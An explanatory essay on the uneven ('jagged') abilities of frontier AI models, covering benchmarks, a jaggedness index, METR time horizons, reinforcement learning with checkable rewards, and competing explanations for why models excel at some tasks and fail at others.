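# Uneven abilities and the limits of generalisation in frontier AI models

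## What does it mean to say that an AI model's abilities are uneven?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have uneven abilities. They do some work that only a handful of experts can do, but fail at other work that most people find easy. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, or "jagged intelligence". It means that a model's success at one task is a poor guide to whether it will succeed at another, at least for anyone who judges difficulty by human standards.

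GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the pattern within a single model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of very hard mathematics. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked the same model 522 questions about everyday images and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why a person stops running after a bus. Human participants got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which currently leads Scale Labs' public ranking for the test, has 55.4%.

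Part of this gap comes from misreading images, since the mathematics questions are given as text and the everyday questions as pictures. Guo and colleagues classified the failed answers from all 25 models they tested and attributed 53% to misread visual evidence, 41% to failure to infer what the scene implied, and only 5% to bad logic.

### Uneven compared with whom?

People are uneven too. A fine surgeon may be hopeless at chess, and nearly every adult can recognise a friend's face while few can solve a differential equation. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, deal with this by comparing a model with a large group of people. The group's results have peaks and valleys of their own. A model whose peaks and valleys fall in the same places counts as smooth on their definition, and so does a model that beats people, or trails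 them, by the same margin at everything. Only a pattern that departs from the human one is jagged. (They also propose a numerical index of how large the departure is.)

Unevenness in this sense depends on which group of people a model is compared with. If a model writes better code than the average adult but worse code than a professional programmer, coding is a peak in the first comparison and a valley in the second. The results also depend on whether the model and the people can use tools. Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to unaided people, and either would do better at arithmetic with a calculator.

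### Where the idea comes from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning was easy for computers and perception was hard, roughly the reverse of how the two feel to people. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has refined them over a very long time, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. If he was right, how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

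In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied the question in office work with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts.

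Some of the consultants then worked through 18 tasks that the researchers had chosen to be within the model's abilities, such as proposing and marketing a new kind of shoe. Compared with the control group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. The other consultants got a business case chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, in which the right recommendation depended on reading a spreadsheet together with interview notes. About 84% of those working without AI reached the correct answer, compared with between 60% and 70% of those using it, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

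The consultants could do that last task well on their own, and access to the model made them worse at it. They could not have predicted this from how difficult the task looked. But the experiment included only one task of this kind, and the researchers had looked for one, so the result shows that such losses happen but not how often. The model tested is also now more than three years old.

The phrase "jagged intelligence" came a year later from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. In a 2024 post quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that some things work extremely well, others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with the human brain, where he wrote that knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. That overstates how even people's abilities are, but the correlation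 is real enough for employers to treat an exam result as a sign of general competence.

Without that correlation, a spectacular result is hard to interpret. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggested two interpretations. Superintelligence may be close, or the kind of intelligence the proof required may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that models capable of such a proof would still struggle to plan a wedding. The article raised the wedding example only as a possibility and did not test it.

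Some apparent unevenness comes from comparing different models. In April 2026 Karpathy complained that people were talking past each other, as The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* recounts. Both groups' reports were accurate, but one group had watched OpenAI's free voice mode fumble simple questions, while the other had watched the company's best paid coding model restructure an entire code base in an hour.

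Ability profiles also change quickly. When the puzzle set ARC-AGI-3 came out in the spring of 2026, the leading systems could not master any of its games, which untrained people can solve. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion. Training changes the weights in stages.

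Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, the unit in which it reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". A good model gives "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The lab repeats this over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts, and the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving as by-products of better prediction.

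Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on selected data, typically with more worked solutions, code and similar material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) calls this topic "Preparing for Reinforcement Learning", which is a fair description of its purpose. The model before reinforcement learning is called the base model.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks instead of imitating text, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can be based on the choices of workers who compare several answers and pick the best. For mathematics and programming, labs can use RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result.

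Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The lab stores the question with its answer, 467. Question, working space and checking program together form an RL environment. (For a programming task the environment would hold a code base, the tools to edit it and a set of unit tests.)

The model now writes, say, eight complete attempts, or rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. Three rollouts add the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5, subtract the 66 numbers counted twice, and get 467. Four skip the subtraction and get 533. One makes a division error and gets a different answer.

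The checking program checks only the final number. It gives the three correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in the three correct rollouts slightly more probable and those in the other five slightly less probable. Training repeats this process on thousands more problems.

The model already used the right method in some of its own attempts, and training made that method more common without anyone explaining the overlap. If all eight attempts had failed, every reward would have been zero, and under the usual methods the model would have learned nothing from the problem. The check also covers only the final answer, so a rollout that reached 467 through two errors that happened to cancel would have received full reward.

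Researchers often use two measures to describe results like those in the example. The pass rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and three successes in eight attempts give an estimate of roughly 38%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the true pass rate is three in eight and the attempts are independent, pass@8 is about 98%. The same model can therefore look mediocre or nearly perfect on the same problem, depending on which measure a paper reports.

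After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can still learn within a session. For example, if a user pastes in the rules of an unfamiliar card game, the model can play it sensibly. This is called in-context learning, and its effects end with the session unless someone supplies the material again. Continual learning, by contrast, would be lasting improvement from experience gained after deployment.

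### New cases and strange cases

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Some of these cases differ much more from the training data than others, which is easy to see in a toy model. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) teaches a small language model the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Each solved puzzle is written as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, each later token names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. The model therefore chooses each move by predicting the next token.

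The puzzle has about ten trillion solvable starting boards, so a practical training set can include only a tiny fraction of them. A model that solves new boards, scrambled in the same way as the training boards, has generalised to new cases of a familiar kind, because it cannot have memorised every board.

If the trainer in Bhatia's set-up had instead thrown out every puzzle whose empty square starts in the top row, those boards would be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ systematically from the training data and are not merely absent from it. The rules are the same, and a person who had learned on the other boards would hardly notice the change. A model that succeeds on familiar boards might also handle these, or it might produce illegal moves because no training sentence had the blank symbol among its first four tokens.

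Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. It would occur, for example, if practice on the 15 puzzle also made the model better at some other puzzle.

With frontier models, familiar tasks are much harder to tell apart from new ones, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. The Yale Review describes how GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021, probably because it remembered them from training, and much worse on later ones.

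### Four faults that look alike

In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a test in which the company Opper asked each of 53 models the question once, and 42 said to walk. A wrong answer like this could reflect any of four faults, and a model can have each of them without the others, so calling the error jaggedness doesn't identify the fault.

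A model's abilities are uneven when it does better on some tasks than on others. For example, a model trained on algebra but never on clocks might learn quickly and solve even bizarre algebra problems at every attempt, yet be unable to read a clock. Its abilities are uneven, but there is nothing wrong with how it learns; a child who has never been taught to read a clock cannot do it either.

Repeating a task shows whether a model is unreliable at it. Asking each model once, as Opper did, cannot distinguish a model that always answers "walk" from one that does so six times in ten. An unreliable model could still have even abilities if it fell short of people by the same small margin on every kind of task.

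Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A model that needed a million practice problems where a student needs a hundred might still end up as broad, as dependable and as adaptable as the student. The car-wash answer can't tell us how sample-efficient the model is, because it shows only the result of the learning and not how much data or practice it took. Poor sample efficiency does tend to accompany poor generalisation, because a learner that draws a broader lesson from each example usually needs fewer of them.

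Testing for poor generalisation requires varying the question. A preprint by Yubo Li and colleagues, which R&D World also describes, found that in six open-source models the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. The models seem to use a rule of thumb that works for ordinary walk-or-drive questions but fails on an unusual one. IBM's publication, IBM Think, attributed the failure partly to the question's ambiguity.

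Poor generalisation can also stay hidden. If a lab could train a model on every kind of task that people do, the model would never face an unfamiliar one, and its abilities might look even no matter how badly it would have handled one. This matters when assessing the 2025 claim by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in The Yale Review). A list of failures, however long, cannot establish that claim without experiments in which researchers know what the model was trained on.

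## How uneven are the best models, and how can that be measured?

Maths and vision scores can't be compared directly because they have no common unit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 13.2 points out of 15 in a school mathematics contest and solved 41% of a set of visual puzzles. These scores don't show that the model was uneven, because the puzzles might be harder for everyone. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind count a model as jagged only where it departs from the human pattern, so they measure each score in units of how much people differ from one another.

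### The jaggedness index

For each task, their method takes the model's score, subtracts the average human score and divides by the human standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from that average. The result is called a z-score. A model that matches the average person gets 0, and one that beats the average by two standard deviations gets 2. The method then clips extreme values at a limit C, so that anything above C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C. For task *i*, with model score *x*, human mean μ and human standard deviation σ, the clipped score is

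$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks, where $\bar{z}'$ is their average:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

A model that beats or trails people by the same margin on every task has a J of 0. J reaches its maximum, C, when a model is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the rest. Clipping prevents a single task on which a model far outperforms people from outweighing all the others.

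Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with C set to 3 and two tests, AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is an early edition of the ARC puzzle series, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
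| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores of 1.99 and −1.02 average 0.49, and each lies 1.50 from that average, so its J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the distance between the two z-scores. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives a J of 0.91. The average rose from 0.49 to 1.38 while J fell by 0.6, so the newer model is both better and smoother. Most of the change came from the puzzles, where the score went from well below the human average to somewhat above it.

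### What moves the number

Two tasks prove very little about a model, and Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method. J can change a great deal with the choice of tasks. If the list had nine more maths contests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 1.99, making ten maths tests and one puzzle test, J would drop from 1.50 to about 0.86 even though the model had not changed.

So the list needs a justification. It could be based on psychologists' classifications of mental abilities, which have ten to twenty broad categories, or on inventories of working skills, such as the 232 work activities in the US government's O\*NET database or the roughly 14,000 skills in the European Commission's ESCO. It could also be based on what people use models for. Morris and colleagues see drawbacks in each approach. Psychological categories may not predict usefulness at work, skill inventories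 are unwieldy, and patterns of use shift with the economy.

The choice of people to compare against matters just as much. In the worked example, the maths baseline comes from contestants who are good at mathematics, whereas the puzzle baseline does not come from puzzle experts. Ordinary adults would get few AIME questions right, so both models would probably hit the limit of 3 in maths if compared with them. J would then be about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would still be less jagged, but both would score as considerably more jagged than they do with the contestant baseline.

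The tests' ceilings create a third problem. A model with perfect marks on both tests would get a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because human averages and spreads differ between the two. Its J would be about 0.47, so it would count as somewhat jagged despite making no mistakes. Part of the improvement between the two Gemini models is also due to the maths score having almost no room left to rise.

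Clipping has the opposite effect. If a model beat people by 4 standard deviations on one task and by 40 on another, the method would record both as 3, and J would be 0. J would also be 0 for any other model that beat people by at least 3 standard deviations on every task, however uneven its abilities. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human reference point such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile, which would put C at about 2.3 or 3.1. This would give the ceiling a meaning, but the method would still ignore differences above it.

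J also depends on how much people vary. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, the top model read analogue clocks with 50.1% accuracy, against 90.1% for people. That is an earlier result, and newer models may well do better. If individual people's scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the model would sit two standard deviations below them. If the standard deviation were 10 points, it would sit four below, which clipping would reduce to three. In one respect it seems right that the same 40-point gap can count as a moderate weakness or an extreme one, since failing at something nearly everyone can do is stranger than failing at something people vary widely at. But it also means that nobody can calculate J from the percentages that most benchmarks report.

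The index is more useful for tracking change. A lab that kept the tasks and the human baseline fixed could see whether each new model was more even than the last, and whether a particular kind of training widened the gaps between abilities. Even then, the list of z-scores would be more informative than the index, because two models with the same J can have opposite strengths.

### Unevenness within one job

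The clearest recent figures come from a single workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the coding agents that the company's own researchers use can finish a task without human help. (An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results.) The rates for particular kinds of work vary widely:

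| Kind of task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems, which run models for users | 25% |

The rates for monitoring a training run and launching one differ by 44 percentage points, although both tasks belong to the same project and the same person often does both in a day. Much of this variation is lost in broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

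The agents also improved quickly. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, their success rate was 11 points lower on the tasks that were twice as long, while the gap between their best and worst kinds of task was 54 points. The kinds of task may also differ in typical length, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that whether an agent can do a task depends on much more than how long the task takes a person.

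OpenAI calls this a jagged frontier. The figures have no human baseline, so it is unclear whether it is also one in the stricter sense used by Morris and colleagues. Code for serving systems could be difficult for people too, in which case a low success rate would partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices changed. OpenAI warns about this, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agent use rose from half an eight-hour workday per researcher per day to 5.7 workdays, so it would be surprising if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. This can distort success rates in either direction. Suppose agents improve from completing 50% of easy tasks to completing 80%, and users start sending them an equal number of hard tasks, of which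 they complete 20%. The overall rate is still 50%, so the figures show no improvement. But if researchers avoid handing over work they expect agents to fail at, the rates overstate how well agents could do the whole job.

TechRadar reports that agents' work often needs close supervision, because assignments that appear finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix. OpenAI's staff still thought they were better than the agents at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one pretraining researcher doubted that this advantage would last.

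### Longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead times people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. That length is the model's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

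On November 20, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added tasks that take people much longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker performance on tasks that call for judgement. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and by this account its employees considered none of them useful. In another new task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

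The philosophy task is better evidence of jaggedness because it includes a human comparison. Many human researchers' proposals would also fail to yield a useful new evaluation, so measuring the gap between models and people on the evaluation-design task would require knowing how many human designs the same staff would have accepted. Even so, both results agree with the opinions of OpenAI's researchers, who also saw judgement as the agents' weakness. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same coverage, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

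Time horizons depend on human baselines, just as J does. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR's original analysis treats each task's human time as exact. That time is the average of successful attempts, even if few people tried the task, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The growth rate was much less sensitive, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

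So the trend is more trustworthy than the level, at least on tasks like METR's, but those tasks may not resemble ordinary work. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person. A model with a three-year time horizon therefore couldn't necessarily replace someone on a three-year project.

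Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, and that forecasts based on these benchmarks greatly overestimate what models can do at work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

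The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. Assuming that tasks typically take about three hours in the shorter band and just under six in the longer one, we can fit an S-shaped curve of success against task length through the two rates for each month. The estimated task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. Newsroom America gives METR's doubling time as four months. But the estimated length for 80% success hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16.

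Those last two numbers lie far outside the range of the data, and the changing mix of delegated tasks affects all of them. Still, they suggest that Naam and METR could both be right about the pace, because the agents began to complete much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who needs correct work without having to check it. Naam's point about levels also holds, because two hours is far shorter than the year-long tasks that some forecasts expect models to complete by next year.

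### Do abilities rise together?

Labs and evaluators often sum up a model in one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and OpenAI keeps an internal version. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 and Epoch AI's by 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two use different benchmarks. A single number is informative only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

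People's abilities do correlate in this way, and psychologists call the shared component the general factor, or *g*. Scores would also correlate across a collection of old and new models, even if getting better at law didn't improve a model's logic, because newer models are larger and better trained and so score higher on nearly everything. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. A general factor in such a collection of models would justify using a single index to rank models from different years, but it would not show that the abilities depend on one another.

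Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, argue that models' abilities in different domains have become less closely linked. They tested 304 models on Chinese-language questions from a pool of 207,843 items in seven domains. They then ranked the models several times with different weights, for instance favouring professional knowledge or reasoning, and recorded each model's largest change in rank. They report a figure of 11.4 places, against about 5 in older benchmarks, and conclude that modern models are specialised and not generally superior. Their early data also suggested that improving a model at law does not guarantee that it improves at logic.

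This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it seems, because eleven places is a small move in a field of 304. If every model moved that far, the old and new rankings would still have a correlation of about 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Closely matched models can also swap places over tiny differences in score. The finding matters most to someone choosing among the top models. For example, Fang and colleagues describe one that ranks 8th under balanced weights and 32nd in professional scenarios. The finding is much less useful for judging whether the abilities of strong and weak models differ across the board.

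*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including forms of memory, control of attention and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and social understanding. Benchmarks don't usually record which of these a question requires, so the researchers wrote a scale for each capability, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (needed at a level few people reach), and had a language model label the questions. They then estimated the level at which each system began to fail. They compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which is much more useful for prediction than knowing that she cleared 85% of the bars she attempted.

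The systems varied more across capabilities than across model families, and models from competing companies tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses. This is consistent with a common pattern that sets models apart from people, but the scales could produce some of the similarity. Prunty and colleagues set the levels by intuitively judging how many people would reach each one, without first testing people. If level 3 for one capability were harder than level 3 for another, all six systems would show a dip there, whatever their real abilities.

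If abilities do rise together from one model to the next, models can still be jagged. Suppose three models have these z-scores relative to people:

| Model | Mathematics | Everyday vision | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Newest | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |

Mathematics and vision scores correlate perfectly across the three models, so a single number ranks them without losing any information. Yet each model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at vision, and J stays the same. A correlation compares the models with each other, so a weakness they all share doesn't affect it. J compares them with people, so it includes that weakness. A rising capabilities index therefore doesn't show that models are becoming more even, nor does a persistent weakness show that progress is narrow.

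### What an average leaves out

The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2026 that an average score can misstate a model's value for a particular mix of work. For example, the five OpenAI success rates in the table of research tasks average 48%. A team that split its agents' work equally between monitoring and technical questions would see them succeed about 76% of the time, compared with 27% for a team that split the work equally between environment-building and serving code.

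The difference in value can be even greater, because failures take time to check and clear up. Suppose each success saves a researcher three hours and each failure wastes one. The first team gains about two hours per task. The second gains about five minutes, and would lose time if failures took slightly longer to deal with. A manager who relied on the 48% average would expect both teams to gain a little under an hour per task.

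To deal with this, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields to rate how much each of the 18 capabilities mattered for their activities. They combined the ratings with the AI profiles to estimate how well each system suited the work. The ratings were fairly similar, with most activities depending on a shared core of capabilities, so an average over those capabilities might mislead less than the contrast between OpenAI's tasks suggests. But a weighted average lets a strength make up for a weakness, and in a job it often can't. For example, an assistant that reads contracts very well but misreads the scanned signature page should not get half credit for the task. Prunty and colleagues treat their scores as a way to choose what to try out, because the weights show how much a capability matters but not whether a system has enough of it.

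## Why do models become strong at some tasks and not at others?

Frontier models tend to be best at tasks they have had plenty of chances to practise. Most explanations of their unevenness start from this observation but differ on what limits practice. The explanations are compatible, and each leaves out cases that another covers easily.

### Tasks that a program can check

Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that the best predictor of which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether someone could write down the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. With machine learning, a developer can instead write down the goal and let training find a network that meets it. He argues that the best predictor now is whether an automatic process can reward a successful attempt. If so, the model can practise until it does the task extremely well, possibly better than top experts. Otherwise, the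 developer has to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over.

Mathematics fits this account well. A program that checks only the final number, as in the example of counting multiples of 3 and 5, accepts a solution whose mistakes happen to cancel. Lean, a language for writing proofs, avoids this problem because a computer can check every step. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) calls the use of Lean a key move in the progress of language models, which struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago.

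An automatic check is not enough to make a model good at a task. Reading a clock is as easy to check as arithmetic, since a program could draw a million clock faces and label each with the correct time. Yet the top model in Stanford's AI Index did far worse than people at reading clocks.

Karpathy wants tasks to be "rewardable", which requires a way to check each attempt. He also sets two conditions about repetition. Tasks should be "resettable", so that a new attempt can start, and "efficient", so that the model can make many attempts.

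### Tasks that a model can repeat

When a model uses a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would, the outcome is often easy to check, such as whether a parcel was ordered. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asks why models had still improved more slowly at this than at coding. He answers that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that the lab can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point.

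For a coding task, the lab puts a code base with a missing feature into a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, and runs a thousand agents, each in its own copy. Only the agents' choices differ, so the training algorithm can connect differences in reward to those choices. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Labs can build clones of shops and email programs, but this takes a lot of human work. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once models can write faithful clones themselves.

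He argues that repetition matters this much only because models need so many attempts to learn. Someone who learned to use a checkout after two or three purchases could practise on the real site instead of a clone. Some skills can't be practised on a clone at all, because a court case or an election campaign takes months and nobody can rerun it a thousand times with one decision changed.

Patel's description of computer use as slow hardly fits short tasks. In June 2026, when he was writing, the leading model scored 83.4% on the OSWorld benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. His description fits longer tasks better. In *OSWorld2.0*, a successor with long workflows, the best model completed only 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

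By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with partial credit, on the tasks that work without internet access. A leaderboard from Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, with 41.7% of tasks fully completed, but with modified tasks and grading. Because the versions differ, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Good clones could have produced the improvement, as Patel predicted, but so could better vision or more training of any kind.

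Many computer-use tasks could also already be repeated. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. Each task runs in its own copy of the operating system, which starts in about 30 seconds, and a script checks the result. So the obstacle Patel describes applies much more to live websites than to a calendar or a text editor.

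Other causes he mentions are that models see much less high-quality image and video data than text in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of a model's context window. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) broke over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, and some of the errors it identified suggest similar causes. They include misplaced clicks, which look more like a weakness in vision than a lack of identical copies, although more practice might fix either.

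Grindability does not explain GPT-6 Astra's poor score on questions about everyday images, because anyone can store the questions with their pictures and answers and put them to a model as often as they like. The same is true of questions about clock faces. Perhaps nobody at the labs thought such questions were worth much training.

### What developers choose to train on

Karpathy has since moved towards this view. He said in a talk, which Dubach describes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, that users are at the mercy of what labs "put into the mix". Chess is one of his examples. A program can check and replay a chess game perfectly, so a model that plays badly may have seen too few games. He also thinks that labs prefer to train on tasks that customers will pay for, which would help explain why models have improved much faster at coding than at reading clocks.

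OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the model scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for its predecessor. Its score for transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1, while its score on a test of professional health questions rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%. Selective training would produce such uneven gains. But OpenAI does not mention training on sheet music in its announcement, and a general improvement in vision might also have raised the transcription score.

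Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn the idea into a formal theory. A training run has a finite budget of changes to the weights, and changes that serve one ability may do little for another. Let $C_i$ measure ability *i*, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training error, so that each training step moves the weights in the direction $-g$. The share of the step's "energy" that goes to ability *i* is

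$$E_i=\frac{|\langle\nabla C_i,g\rangle|}{\sum_j|\langle\nabla C_j,g\rangle|}$$

Here $\nabla C_i$ is the direction in which ability *i* would grow fastest, and the angle brackets measure how much two directions overlap. The shares add up to 1, so a larger share for coding leaves less for everything else.

Shu and Wei argue that a lasting concentration of energy on a few abilities makes gains uneven. This is close to true by definition, because the numerator of the fraction already approximates the size of ability *i*'s change in that step, apart from the step size. Their predictions have more content. For example, they expect concentration early in training to predict later unevenness better than model size does, and larger models with the same narrow training goal to remain uneven. They report no experiments.

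Gains in robotics are hard to explain by developers' choice of training data. In November 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.2 was much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Related material in the training data may have helped, but one would not have predicted the result from a list of the tasks Anthropic chose.

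Shu and Wei allow for such cases. If the directions that improve two abilities point the same way, training on one also improves the other. But unless someone measures this overlap beforehand, almost any result is consistent with the theory.

Patel raised a practical objection to relying on chosen tasks in his December 2025 essay *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*. He argued that every job involves a hundred daily decisions that depend on context and change from day to day, so no predefined set of skills could automate even one job. The Mac benchmark offers a loose parallel, though it used ready-made software instructions instead of training. On tasks that matched one of these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for an agent that worked only from screenshots. On tasks without a matching instruction, the advantage disappeared, and most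 models did worse than with screenshots alone.

### Practice that differs from the work

A model can learn the wrong thing from practising a task, even when the task is checkable, repeatable and a high priority for the lab. Lee explains this with the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics for the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates.

The company Figure used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot to walk, collecting what it described as years of demonstrations in a few hours. The real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach in simulation because a hammer slips and twists in the hand, while the floor barely moves under a robot's steps. A simulation that gets the friction slightly wrong may reward a grip that fails on a real hammer.

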